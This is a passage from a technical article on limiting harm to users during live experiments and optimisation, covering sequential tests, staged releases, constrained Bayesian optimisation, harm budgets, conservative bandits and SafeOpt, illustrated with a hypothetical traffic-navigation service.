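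Early data can also mislead because frequent users turn up first. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) divides an experiment into unstable, overlapping and representative stages. On 600 experiments, its method raised the rate of true positives by 28–37% and cut false positives by 17–29%. After WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, adopted it, the average experiment ran 20.7% longer. It makes sense to wait for a representative sample before adopting a configuration, but not before stopping one that is already producing complaints.

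### LinkedIn's staged releases

The professional network LinkedIn runs thousands of experiments a year and releases new features in stages, usually to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, found that staff had been choosing the stages themselves, in over 300 different sequences, and spending about six days on each. Their system, named for speed, quality and risk, recommends when to move on. It defines the risk of releasing a feature to a share $q$ of users as

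$$R(q) = |\delta|\cdot g(r)\cdot h(q),$$

where $\delta$ is the relative change in some measure such as revenue, and $r$ is the share of traffic that the feature affects. The functions $g$ and $h$ return $r$ and $q$ but never fall below a minimum, so a severe harm counts as risky even if it reaches very few people. A sequential test then decides whether the risk is tolerable, too high or still unclear.

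The company's settings favour speed. It accepts a 20% chance of expanding a feature that is too risky but only a 1% chance of wrongly holding one back, because its other systems catch bad experiments quickly. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, it expands the feature to more users. A navigation service should reverse both choices. With 20% false alarms and 1% misses, Wald's test in the complaint example would stop a harmful configuration after about 94 trips on average, though it would also abandon one in five acceptable configurations. If a trial's results are unclear, the service should keep the trial at its current share or return to the baseline.

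When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments through the system, 71% reached the 50% stage, in about half the time they had originally taken. The system flagged the other 29%, but these features were not necessarily harmful, because the test flags large changes in either direction and many features are meant to cause them. The early recommendations were consistent. At the 5% stage, the system allowed 58% of experiments to expand after one day, and it would have allowed all of those to expand after seven days too.

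A long, small test can cause more harm than a short, larger one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a feature that lowers revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks exposes as many people as 1.4 days at full release, but doesn't provide enough data to detect the loss. Testing it on 50% for two days exposes fewer people and does provide enough data. For drivers, this argument applies only to mild harms, after a small first stage has ruled out severe ones.

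An idea may still be worth pursuing after its trial is stopped. Mao and Bojinov (2021), in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, describe an advertising feature at LinkedIn that improved the main measures in its first stage but left small campaigns unable to spend their budgets. The team found the setting responsible, made it adapt to each campaign, and launched the corrected version. Mao and Bojinov estimate that releasing in stages added a further 20% improvement in one of the company's main measures over seven months of experiments. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, calculate the size of each stage from a limit on total harm.

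### Netflix's alarms and the problem of moving traffic

Engineers call a small first release of software a canary test. At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues applied their sequential test to two faulty software versions. In one, videos took longer to start. The test detected the problem after about 65 seconds, and the alert to developers kept that version from wider release. In the other, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the test detected it after 11 seconds. Netflix's existing method, which used ordinary tests at fixed times, would have needed 30 minutes or more. In a later canary test, Lindon and Kallus detected a rise in out-of-memory crashes almost immediately, although a memory leak can take hours to crash a device.

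Netflix can decide in seconds because it receives so many events. If each trip took ten minutes, CrowdNav's 500 cars would complete about 50 trips a minute, and only five of those would belong to the trial at the 10% stage. At that rate, collecting even the 146 trips for Wald's test would take about half an hour.

Gradual release also creates a statistical trap when traffic changes between stages. In these invented figures, the new configuration has fewer complaints than the baseline both in quiet hours and in the rush hour:

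| Period | Share of trips in the trial | New configuration | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours, 5,000 trips | 10% | 10 complaints in 500 (2%) | 135 in 4,500 (3%) |
| Rush hour, 5,000 trips | 30% | 135 in 1,500 (9%) | 350 in 3,500 (10%) |
| Both together | 20% | 145 in 2,000 (7.3%) | 485 in 8,000 (6.1%) |

The new configuration looks worse when the periods are pooled, because three-quarters of its trips fell in the rush hour. In the same way, a harmful configuration would look safe if its release expanded as the roads emptied. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Fiez, Gamez and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Experimental Design and Counterfactual Inference*, illustrate it with a retailer's web page, where an algorithm shifts most of the traffic to the marketing message that does worse on most days. They divide each period's count by the share of traffic that the version received,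 which estimates the total if everyone had received it. Here that gives $10/0.1+135/0.3=550$ complaints for the new configuration and $135/0.9+350/0.7=650$ for the baseline, which correctly ranks the new configuration as better.

The correction works only if the baseline group keeps running throughout the trial. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that in staged releases of machine-learning models, conditions may also drift during the comparison, and the same drift may have corrupted the data used to build the new version. It therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin that triggers a rollback as quantities to test. CrowdNav's 12% limit and its check every ten trips should also be tested, in simulated runs at several traffic levels, before any driver depends on them.

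## Constrained Bayesian optimisation and budgets for harm

Early stopping shortens a harmful trial, but the optimiser can also consider complaints earlier, when it chooses which configuration to try. Constrained Bayesian optimisation does this by fitting one model for trip overhead and another for the complaint rate. It looks for a final configuration that keeps complaints within a limit, but it may run trials that probably exceed that limit. Other methods add a budget for the harm that drivers suffer during the trials.

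### Two unknown functions

Let $f(x)$ be the median trip overhead under configuration $x$, $c(x)$ its true complaint rate and $\ell$ the highest complaint rate the operator will accept. The problem is

$$\min_x f(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x)\le \ell .$$

Nobody has a formula for either function, so the optimiser has to learn both from trials. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, describe a food company that wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters like. Drivers who complain correspond to tasters who dislike the cookie.

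Trip overhead and the complaint rate each have their own model. An ordinary Gaussian process works for trip overhead. The complaint rate must lie between 0 and 1, so its Gaussian process describes a hidden quantity $h(x)$ that can take any value, and $c(x)=\Phi(h(x))$ converts it into a rate. Because the complaint data are counts, the number of complaints in a trial follows a binomial distribution with that rate.

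A trial can't show for certain whether a configuration meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 6% and 5,000 independent trips produce 290 complaints, or 5.8%. On that evidence alone, there is about a 27% chance that the true rate is above 6%. Gelbart and colleagues therefore require the final configuration to satisfy the constraint with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta=5\%$, a measured rate of 5.8% would fail this test, but 5.4% would pass.

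### Why the optimiser tries a probable violation

The acquisition function is a small change to expected improvement. A faster configuration is no use to the operator if it breaks the limit, so its improvement counts as zero in that case. If the uncertainties about overhead and complaints are independent, the average improvement splits into a product:

$$a(x)=\mathrm{EI}(x)\cdot \Pr\big(c(x)\le\ell\big).$$

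The best overhead so far, $y^*$, now comes only from configurations that appear to satisfy the constraint. With several constraints, the formula multiplies by the probability of satisfying each one.

Suppose the optimiser has two candidates. A has an expected improvement of 0.15 and a 30% chance of meeting the complaint limit, so its score is $0.15\times0.30=0.045$. B has an expected improvement of 0.04 and a 95% chance of meeting the limit, so its score is 0.038. The optimiser tries A, despite a 70% chance of a violation. A would score higher than B as long as its chance of meeting the limit stayed above about 25%.

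That choice makes sense if a failed trial only takes up time. But on a live service, if A turns out to have a complaint rate of 10%, its 5,000 trips produce 500 complaints, 300 more than at the baseline rate of 4%. The score also includes the probability of crossing 6% but not the size of the violation, so a likely rate of 6.1% and a likely rate of 40% can count the same.

The confidence requirement $1-\delta$ applies to the configuration the operator finally adopts, not to each trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, states that constrained Bayesian optimisation "explicitly allows constraint violations during optimization". An operator could instead require 90% confidence before every trial, which would exclude A and select B. SafeOpt takes this idea much further.

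The independence assumption is also doubtful for CrowdNav, where slow trips cause all the complaints. The product is too low if a configuration that turns out faster than predicted also tends to produce fewer complaints than predicted, and too high if the gain for most drivers comes from sending a few on long detours.

### Noisy results, information and trust regions

In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) trace the score to work by Schonlau and colleagues in 1998 on problems without measurement noise. They cite Gardner and colleagues (2014) for evidence that it works well in practice.

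Gelbart and colleagues added a way to handle noisy constraints and to measure the objective and the constraint separately. The cookie company can easily calculate calories and skip the taste test for a recipe that has too many. A live CrowdNav trial measures overhead and complaints together, but an operator with a good simulator could estimate overhead first and expose drivers only to promising configurations. The method also accepts constraints that are already known. Their example is a mixture of chemicals that explodes, which would be dangerous to discover by experiment.

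Letham and colleagues worked on experiments in which the noise is about as large as the effects. The optimiser then can't be sure which past trial was best or which ones met the limit. Earlier methods dealt with this by inserting the model's best guess. Letham and colleagues found that such a search tends to run many trials close together, at configurations with a good objective value that may or may not meet the limit. On a road, drivers would get one borderline configuration after another. Their alternative, noisy expected improvement, averages over the possibilities:

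1. Draw one plausible set of true overheads and complaint rates for all past trials from the two models.
2. Find the best configuration that meets the limit in that set, and calculate every candidate's score against it.
3. Repeat with many draws and average the scores.

In tests on four artificial problems, each repeated 100 times, this method found the best configurations on three and tied for first on the fourth.

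*Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) introduced the method that tied with it there. The method scores a trial by how much the result should reduce uncertainty about where the best permitted configuration lies. On the other three problems, it did worse than even the best-guess version of expected improvement. Letham and colleagues say its approximations are too complicated for them to tell why.

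An information-based score adds an incentive to run trials that break the limit, a drawback for drivers that those tests could not show. Constrained expected improvement gives no credit for what the optimiser learns from a violation. Letham and colleagues see this as a limitation, because a trial outside the permitted region can improve the model and lead to better configurations later. A score that counts this benefit may find the best configuration sooner.

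Trust-region methods restrict where the next trial can be. *SCBO*, the algorithm in *Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020), searches within a box around the best configuration so far, enlarging the box after successes and shrinking it after failures. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (Ascia, Raponi and colleagues, 2025) points out that when few configurations satisfy the constraints, a search may use up much of its allowance of trials before it finds one. Its algorithm uses models of both the objective and the constraints to place the region, and was tested on problems with 2 to 60 settings. A navigation service mostly avoids this difficulty because its baseline should already meet the limit. The box also benefits drivers by keeping trials near a configuration that worked, but it is designed to make the search efficient and can still contain harmful configurations.

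### Two experiments at Facebook

Letham and colleagues used their method for dozens of optimisations at Facebook and describe two in detail, only the first of which exposed users to the trials.

In that experiment, they tuned six settings of an indexer, which gathers content from various sources and passes items to a ranking model, to raise one measure while keeping another above a minimum. The first batch had 31 configurations spread evenly over the whole range, and users received all of them in a live test. The algorithm used the results to choose three more configurations for the second batch. At least one of these three met the constraint and beat both the baseline and everything in the first batch.

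This is good evidence that the method can find an improvement with very few guided trials. It is weaker evidence that the method protects users, because 31 of the 34 configurations came from a design that did not use the constraint. The objective and the constraint were also strongly negatively correlated (−0.78), so configurations that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The paper does not report the total loss to users during the first batch. An operator who cares about that loss could start with a few configurations near the baseline, although the models would then have less data on the rest of the range.

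The second experiment tuned seven settings of the software that compiles and runs Facebook's code. The researchers wanted to reduce processor time without increasing peak memory use. They replayed a sample of user traffic on isolated machines, so a bad configuration could not slow down anyone's page. Each test took several hours, and they usually ran three at a time.

The experiment began with 30 evenly spread configurations, and the algorithm then chose another 70. The median probability of satisfying the memory constraint was 0.77 in the first group and 0.89 in the second. Nearly all of the 70 reduced processor time compared with the baseline, and the best configuration was the 83rd of the 100. The results went into the public version of the software.

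A median of 0.89 means that half of the algorithm's choices had at least an 11% chance of breaking the limit. If the average was also 0.89, about eight of the 70 choices would have broken it. That hardly matters on isolated machines, but eight violations on CrowdNav would affect 40,000 trips.

### CrowdNav's budget of complaints

A budget limits the total harm done during a search. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues proposed a scheme for CrowdNav that treats complaints as a cost and caps their total. They describe cautious strategies that end an experiment when its actual or predicted cost reaches a threshold, and bolder ones that keep collecting data even when the cost is high.

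Suppose an operator has a budget of 1,500 complaints and runs trials of 5,000 trips each. If the first four trials produce 250, 300, 450 and 220 complaints, 280 remain. A fifth trial as good as the baseline would use 200 of them, but a trial with a 12% complaint rate would use 600, and the operator can't tell in advance which it will be. Because complaints arrive one at a time, the software can stop the trial at the 280th. Up to 500 drivers may still be on the road then. Under CrowdNav's complaint rule, they would add about 250 more complaints if all their trips were slow, so the operator should reserve part of the budget for them.

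Because the budget covers total harm, seven trials of the baseline would use 1,400 of the 1,500. Counting only excess complaints avoids this, but the operator then needs a reliable estimate of the baseline complaint rate in the same traffic. Neither version works for crashes, because they are too rare.

### Violation-aware Bayesian optimisation

A complaint budget does not affect which configuration the optimiser chooses until the budget runs out. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, brought the budget into that choice. Their algorithm assigns each trial a violation cost, which is zero within the limit and rises with the size of the violation. For CrowdNav it could be

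$$v(x)=\big(\max\{c(x)-\ell,\,0\}\big)^2,$$

in squared percentage points. With a 6% limit, a trial at 7% costs 1, a trial at 8% costs 4 and a trial at 9% costs 9. If $B_t$ is what remains of the budget before trial $t$, the algorithm solves

$$\max_x\ \mathrm{EI}(x)\,\Pr\big(c(x)\le\ell\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(v(x)\le\beta_t B_t\big)\ge 1-\epsilon_t .$$

The objective is the same score as before. The new condition requires high confidence that the next trial will use no more than a share $\beta_t$ of the remaining budget.

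Candidates A and B show the difference. Suppose the budget is 10, the optimiser may use all of it on the next trial, and $\epsilon_t$ is 1%. The complaint rate may then exceed the limit by up to $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ points. The effect on A depends on how precisely the model can predict A's complaint rate.

| Candidate | Predicted complaint rate | Standard deviation | Chance of meeting the 6% limit | Chance of staying within the budget |
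|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, precise prediction | 6.26% | 0.5 points | 30% | Over 99.9% |
| A, vague prediction | 7.05% | 2 points | 30% | 85% |
| B | 5.18% | 0.5 points | 95% | Over 99.9% |

With the precise prediction, A will probably break the limit by a little, so the algorithm tries A. With the vague prediction, there is a 15% chance that A alone would exceed the whole budget, so the algorithm tries B. Constrained expected improvement would choose A in both cases.

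Squaring the violation penalises harm more heavily when it is concentrated in one trial than when it is spread over several. Ten trials at 7% would use up the budget and produce 500 complaints above the limit, while a single trial at 9.16% would use it up with only 158. An operator who cares about the total number of annoyed drivers should use a linear penalty, and one who mainly fears a very bad trial should use the square.

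If the model's probabilities are correct, the chance of completing all $T$ trials within the budget is at least $\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\epsilon_t)$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the risk allowed in trial $t$. Allowing 1% per trial gives only 82% over 20 trials, and reaching 95% requires about 0.26% per trial. The calculation no longer holds when the model is wrong. Conformal methods are meant to address this by correcting the safety margin using the violations observed so far.

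Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a detailed simulation of a cooling system. It adjusted a valve and two fan speeds to reduce power use while keeping the refrigerant leaving the compressor below 331 kelvin. Brief, small overshoots do little damage, but large ones can wreck the machine. With a budget of 10, the algorithm cut power by about 9% in 20 trials compared with the best starting point, and stayed within the budget. Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation improved slightly more slowly and exceeded the same budget more than tenfold, mostly after step 12, when it made large changes to the valve while the indoor fan was running slowly. A method designed to avoid all violations improved much more slowly. Raising the budget to 20 helped little.

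The comparison covers one simulated machine, and the paper mentions no repeated runs. Still, it suggests that a small allowance for violations can provide most of the speed of an unrestricted search. For the same to be true of traffic, violations there would usually have to be small, but a jam can make the complaint rate jump.

Some related methods limit the number of constraint violations. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes these as a special case of constrained Bayesian optimisation. Counting violations suits a robot that either falls over or doesn't, but for drivers, complaint rates of 6.1% and 40% would count equally as violations.

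### Conservative bandits: earning the right to explore

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The algorithm has to keep its total expected reward above a fixed fraction of what the baseline would have earned:

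$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t .$$

Here $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $s$, $\mu_0$ is that of the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the permitted loss. The difference between the two sides is the budget. Each round that uses the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, and each round that uses a sufficiently bad option reduces it.

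For CrowdNav, the reward can be the share of trips without a complaint. A baseline with a 4% complaint rate has a reward of 0.96. With $\alpha=1\%$, the search may average up to 248 complaints per 5,000-trip trial. The baseline produces 200, so each baseline trial leaves 48 for later trials. A new configuration whose complaint rate could plausibly be as high as 10% could produce 500 complaints, 252 above the allowance, so the service must run six baseline trials before trying it.

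The algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows:

1. Calculate a plausible highest and lowest reward for each option from the results so far.
2. Pick the option with the highest upper value.
3. Work out what the budget would be if this option and all earlier choices had their lowest plausible rewards.
4. Run the option if that budget is zero or more. Otherwise, run the baseline.

The lowest plausible reward for an untried option is zero. On CrowdNav, this means assuming that every driver will complain, so the rule requires 99 baseline trials before one trial of an untried configuration. At 100 minutes each, the baseline trials would last almost seven days. If each round is a single trip, the rule requires only 99 baseline trips before one experimental trip. It therefore works much better in small rounds, which is another argument for releasing new configurations gradually. However, a few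 experimental cars can't show how a configuration performs when everyone uses it, because the cars affect one another.

Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint holds at every moment with high probability. The constrained search loses more than an unconstrained one, and the extra loss grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, so halving the permitted loss roughly doubles the extra loss. In simulations with five options and $\alpha=10\%$, averaged over about 4,000 runs, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as its unconstrained version.

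A method that treats each option separately is impractical with tens of thousands of router configurations. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) assumes that rewards are a linear function of known features, so trying one configuration gives information about others. The operator can also choose how often the constraint must hold. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a version that enforces it only at set checkpoints, and in the paper's experiments the budget sometimes fell below zero between checkpoints. A service that checked its budget every Sunday could give drivers very bad routes on Monday and still meet the constraint by making up the loss before the next check.

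These calculations become harder when the baseline's performance is uncertain. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, shows that comparing the new configuration's lowest plausible reward with the baseline's highest can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the baseline's reward lies between 0.94 and 0.98, and the new configuration is identical to it. With $\alpha=1\%$, this comparison gives $0.94-0.99\times0.98=-0.03$ and reduces the budget for harm. But the two rewards are equal whatever their value, so the new reward exceeds 99% of the baseline's by at least $0.01\times0.94=0.0094$, and the configuration should add to the budget.

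Cheng's algorithm bounds the difference directly, and an extended version recalculates the bounds for past decisions as new data arrive. The table shows how often each version fell back on the baseline in simulations of 200 rounds, with a small difference between options and no starting reserve.

| Method | After trials of varied options | After trials of the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
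| Bounds on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Bounds on the difference, recalculated | 0.5% | 12.1% |

The last column is closer to a navigation service's situation, with years of data about one configuration and little about any other. None of these methods broke the constraint in the tests, while a search without a budget broke it in 16.4% of runs with baseline-only data. The simulations assumed linear rewards and stable conditions, and Cheng does not claim that the results hold when conditions change.

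A tighter budget also limits how good the final result can be. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) reports a test in which an algorithm picked among controllers while limiting their average overshoot. Tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the lowest achievable loss from 0.116 to 0.292. No choice of controllers could have met a limit below about 0.44 cm. Similarly, a CrowdNav operator could set a complaint limit that no configuration can meet in rush-hour traffic.

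### When the whole budget goes on one trial

A budget for the whole search allows one severe trial if the other trials were mild enough. In the CrowdNav example, 47 baseline trials together produce 2,256 fewer complaints than their combined allowance. A trial in which every trip is slow would produce about 2,500 complaints, roughly 2,250 more than its allowance of 248, so the total would still satisfy the constraint. This would be true even if none of the drivers in the severe trial had made any of the earlier trips.

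The usual remedy is to add a limit for each trial. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's. With $\alpha=1\%$, no CrowdNav trial could have an expected complaint rate above 4.96%, however many complaints earlier trials had avoided.

Their algorithm must learn without breaking this limit. When it can't yet show that an option is good enough, it runs a mixture of the baseline and a random option, weighted mostly towards the baseline. If the baseline has a route randomisation of 0.10 and the random option has 0.30, a mixture with 10% of the weight on the random option has 0.12. Under the linear model, a small enough change can lower the reward only slightly, but when traffic is close to jamming, a small change may lower it much more.

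Moradipari and colleagues prove that the number of these cautious rounds grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, whereas an earlier bound grew with its square root. A limit on every round therefore need not slow a long search much, but this result provides little reassurance for a search of 20 trials. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits (2026)* keeps the same limit on every round while learning several related tasks together, which could help a service tuning its router for several similar cities.

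An operator can combine a limit on each trial with a total budget. Suppose that each trial must have a 99% predicted chance of a complaint rate below 8%, and that the whole search may cause 600 excess complaints over a 4% baseline. A trial at exactly 8% causes 200 excess complaints, so the budget covers three trials at that rate. The precise version of candidate A would meet the trial limit and the vague version would not. Even if every trial meets the limit, over 20 trials there could be an 18% chance that at least one has a complaint rate of 8% or more. The sequential test described earlier would usually stop a trial running at 8% long before it caused 200 excess complaints.

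A limit per trial still allows severe harm to some of the people in it. Moradipari and colleagues' rule limits the expected outcome, so a patient in a clinical trial can still do much worse than expected, although they suggest the rule would protect every patient. Similarly, if 500 driver trips in one district have a complaint rate of 20% and the other 4,500 have a rate of 3.2%, the overall rate is 4.88% and the trial passes the 4.96% limit. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) studies a network of agents that share information with their neighbours, where each agent has its own rewards and must stay close to a baseline in every round. A router that treated each district as an agent could apply the 4.96% limit to each of them, and the district at 20% would then fail.

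## Safe exploration by trying only settings predicted to be safe

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, aims to avoid all violations, whereas a harm budget allows some in return for a faster search. SafeOpt tries a configuration only if the results so far imply, with high probability, that the configuration meets the limit. The search therefore has to start from configurations the operator already knows to be acceptable and work outwards, and it may never reach the best one.

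### How SafeOpt picks the next trial

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed SafeOpt for a reward that must stay above a threshold. The formulas below reverse the signs because here a complaint rate $c(x)$ must stay at or below a limit $\ell$. The original version uses one function to measure both quality and safety, so here the optimiser looks for the lowest complaint rate while keeping every trial within the limit.

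The operator supplies a starting set $S_0$ of configurations known to meet the limit, such as the baseline. Each cycle then has four steps.

First, SafeOpt calculates confidence bounds. The Gaussian process gives each configuration a predicted complaint rate $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, and the true rate should lie in the interval

$$\mu_{t-1}(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

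where $\beta_t$ sets how cautious the bounds are. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so a later trial can narrow an interval but never widen it. Write $\underline{c}_t(x)$ for the lower bound and $\overline{c}_t(x)$ for the upper bound.

Second, it updates the safe set, which contains the configurations that it judges to meet the limit with high probability. This step uses a smoothness limit $L$, the most that the complaint rate can change per unit of distance $d$ between two configurations. If $D$ is the list of all configurations, the safe set is

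$$S_t=\bigcup_{x\in S_{t-1}}\big\{x'\in D:\ \overline{c}_t(x)+L\,d(x,x')\le\ell\big\}.$$

A configuration joins the set if some member is close enough to it, and far enough below the limit, that even the worst permitted change between the two would leave the new configuration within the limit.

Third, SafeOpt finds two groups of useful configurations within the safe set. The possible optima are those whose complaint rate might be the lowest:

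$$M_t=\big\{x\in S_t:\ \underline{c}_t(x)\le\min_{x'\in S_t}\overline{c}_t(x')\big\}.$$

The expanders are those that could enlarge the safe set if their complaint rate turned out to be as low as the model allows:

$$G_t=\big\{x\in S_t:\ \underline{c}_t(x)+L\,d(x,x')\le\ell\ \text{ for some } x'\in D\setminus S_t\big\}.$$

Finally, it runs the configuration with the widest interval in either group:

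$$x_t=\arg\max_{x\in M_t\cup G_t}\big(\overline{c}_t(x)-\underline{c}_t(x)\big).$$

### One step on CrowdNav

Suppose only route randomisation varies, in steps of 0.01, and the complaint limit is 6%. After a trial at the baseline value of 0.10, the upper bound on the complaint rate there is 4.5%. The rate changes by at most 0.30 per unit of randomisation, or 0.3 percentage points for each step. SafeOpt can then certify every setting within

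$$\frac{0.06-0.045}{0.30}=0.05$$

of the baseline, which means 0.05 to 0.15. In the earlier example, expected improvement chose 0.19 for its next trial. SafeOpt would not allow that choice yet.

The table gives invented bounds for three of the eleven certified settings.

| Route randomisation | Bounds on complaint rate | Width | Possible optimum? | Could certify settings as far as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
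| 0.05 | 4.6% to 5.9% | 1.3 points | No | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 3.5% to 4.5% | 1.0 points | Yes | 0.02 and 0.18 |
| 0.15 | 3.0% to 5.8% | 2.8 points | Yes | 0.25 |

The setting 0.05 can't be the best, because even its lower bound is above 4.5%, but a good result there could still extend the safe set downwards. SafeOpt tries 0.15, the most uncertain of the three. If 240 of the 5,000 trips produce complaints, or 4.8%, the bounds narrow to about 4.2% and 5.4%. The new upper bound is 0.6 points below the limit, which is enough for two more steps, so the safe set now ends at 0.17.

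The steps get shorter as the search approaches the limit, and measurement noise reduces the remaining margin. With 5,000 independent trips and bounds two standard errors either side, if a setting's measured rate is above about 5.1%, its data alone can't show that even the nearest neighbouring setting is safe. The operator could halve the error by running the same setting four times, but 20,000 drivers' trips is a lot for one step of 0.01.

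Harm from trials inside the safe set can still add up. If the baseline complaint rate is 4%, 20 trials at 6% would cause 2,000 excess complaints without violating the constraint, so an operator who cares about the total still needs a budget for it.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt stays safe and finds a nearly optimal configuration, under these assumptions:

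- The list of configurations is finite.
- The starting set has at least one member, and every member really does meet the limit.
- The complaint rate never changes faster than $L$, and the operator has supplied a correct value of $L$.
- The complaint rate is regular in the sense that the kernel describes. Formally, its squared norm in the function space that belongs to the kernel is at most a known number $B$.
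- The measurement noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and never exceeds a fixed size.
- The operator sets $\beta_t = 2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)$. Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ trials could provide about the unknown function.
- A trial does not change the state of the system, so each configuration has one true complaint rate, whatever ran before it.

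With probability at least $1-\delta$, two things then hold together. Every trial in the search meets the limit, and after $t^*$ trials the configuration with the lowest upper bound has a complaint rate within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any safe search could reach. The number $t^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}}\ \ge\ \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})},$$

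where $\sigma$ is the noise level in the model and $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ counts the configurations reachable from the starting set with perfect measurements. More reachable configurations, or a demand for more precision, mean a longer search.

The failure probability $\delta$ covers the whole search, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the risk in each trial. However, the prescribed $\beta_t$ is so large that the bounds become very wide. With $\delta=5\%$, at trial 20, they would extend at least 254 standard deviations either side of the prediction, even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1. For a trial of 5,000 trips at a 4% complaint rate, that is about 70 percentage points either side, which is too wide to certify any setting as safe.

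Experimenters therefore use much narrower bounds, typically two or three standard deviations. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, note that a constant multiplier roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, but no longer limits it over the whole search. They also dropped the smoothness limit $L$ in their experiments because it is hard to specify, and treated a setting as safe when the model's own bounds for it met the safety limit.

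### Film ratings and spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a search method that tries whichever option has the highest plausible value and ignores the safety threshold. They also built Safe-UCB, which applies the same rule but chooses only from the safe set.

Safe-UCB, the halfway version, shows why SafeOpt needs its expanders. On 100 artificial functions, each with 100 different starting points, it found worse solutions than SafeOpt on average. It sometimes got stuck because its selection rule gave no weight to testing mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set, even when good ones lay just beyond them.

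The film test used a public dataset of ratings by 943 people for 1,682 films. An algorithm recommended films to a user one at a time, choosing only from films that user had rated, and received the user's actual rating from 1 to 5. A recommendation counted as unsafe if its rating was below the average of all ratings. Each run lasted 300 rounds.

One user had given *Return of the Jedi* a 5, so the search started there. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB tried a wider range of films, and its fourth recommendation was below the threshold. Over the whole test, GP-UCB made an unsafe recommendation much sooner than the two cautious methods, which did so only very rarely. These methods assume that ratings fit a Gaussian process, which real ratings may not do.

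The spinal test was closer to a case where a bad trial hurts. Electrodes on an injured spinal cord can activate leg muscles and help rehabilitation, but a poor choice of electrodes often causes pain. The test used data from 351 stimulations of rats, covering 126 configurations, and required the muscle response to stay above a threshold. GP-UCB again violated this requirement quickly, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations.

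Both tests reused existing data, so a mistake by the algorithm could not annoy a viewer or hurt an animal. They are good evidence that SafeOpt avoids many trials that an ordinary search would run. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform on a live service, where the operator has no set of earlier results to fit the model to.

### A drone that crashed within its limit

On CrowdNav, the operator wants low trip overhead and an acceptable complaint rate, which are two different functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to this case with SafeOpt-MC, which models the objective and each constraint separately. A configuration enters the safe set only if it meets all the constraints, so adding a constraint can only shrink the set. SafeOpt-MC then runs the possible optimum or expander with the widest interval for any of the measured quantities.

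They tested it on a small four-rotor drone by tuning two settings of its flight controller. In one experiment the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the objective was to keep its position close to the target. When the researchers limited only the position error, the algorithm accepted more and more aggressive settings, because those moved the drone fastest. Such settings also amplify errors in the sensor readings, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. When they then also limited the drone's rotation speed to 0.5 radians per second, the search stopped expanding before it broke a limit.

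In the first experiment, the statistics worked and the settings satisfied the researchers' accuracy constraint, but the danger came from something the constraint didn't cover. A complaint limit on CrowdNav would have the same weakness, because complaints are a poor guide to crash risk.

The researchers also included outside conditions in the model. After tuning the drone to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, they used those results to choose safe settings for higher speeds, and reached 1.8 metres per second within the limits. A navigation service might similarly use results from quiet roads to choose safe settings for busy ones, provided it has a known safe configuration for each situation.

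### Spending fewer trials on the edge of the safe set

SafeOpt switches between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best configuration inside it. Three later methods divide their trials between these two tasks differently.

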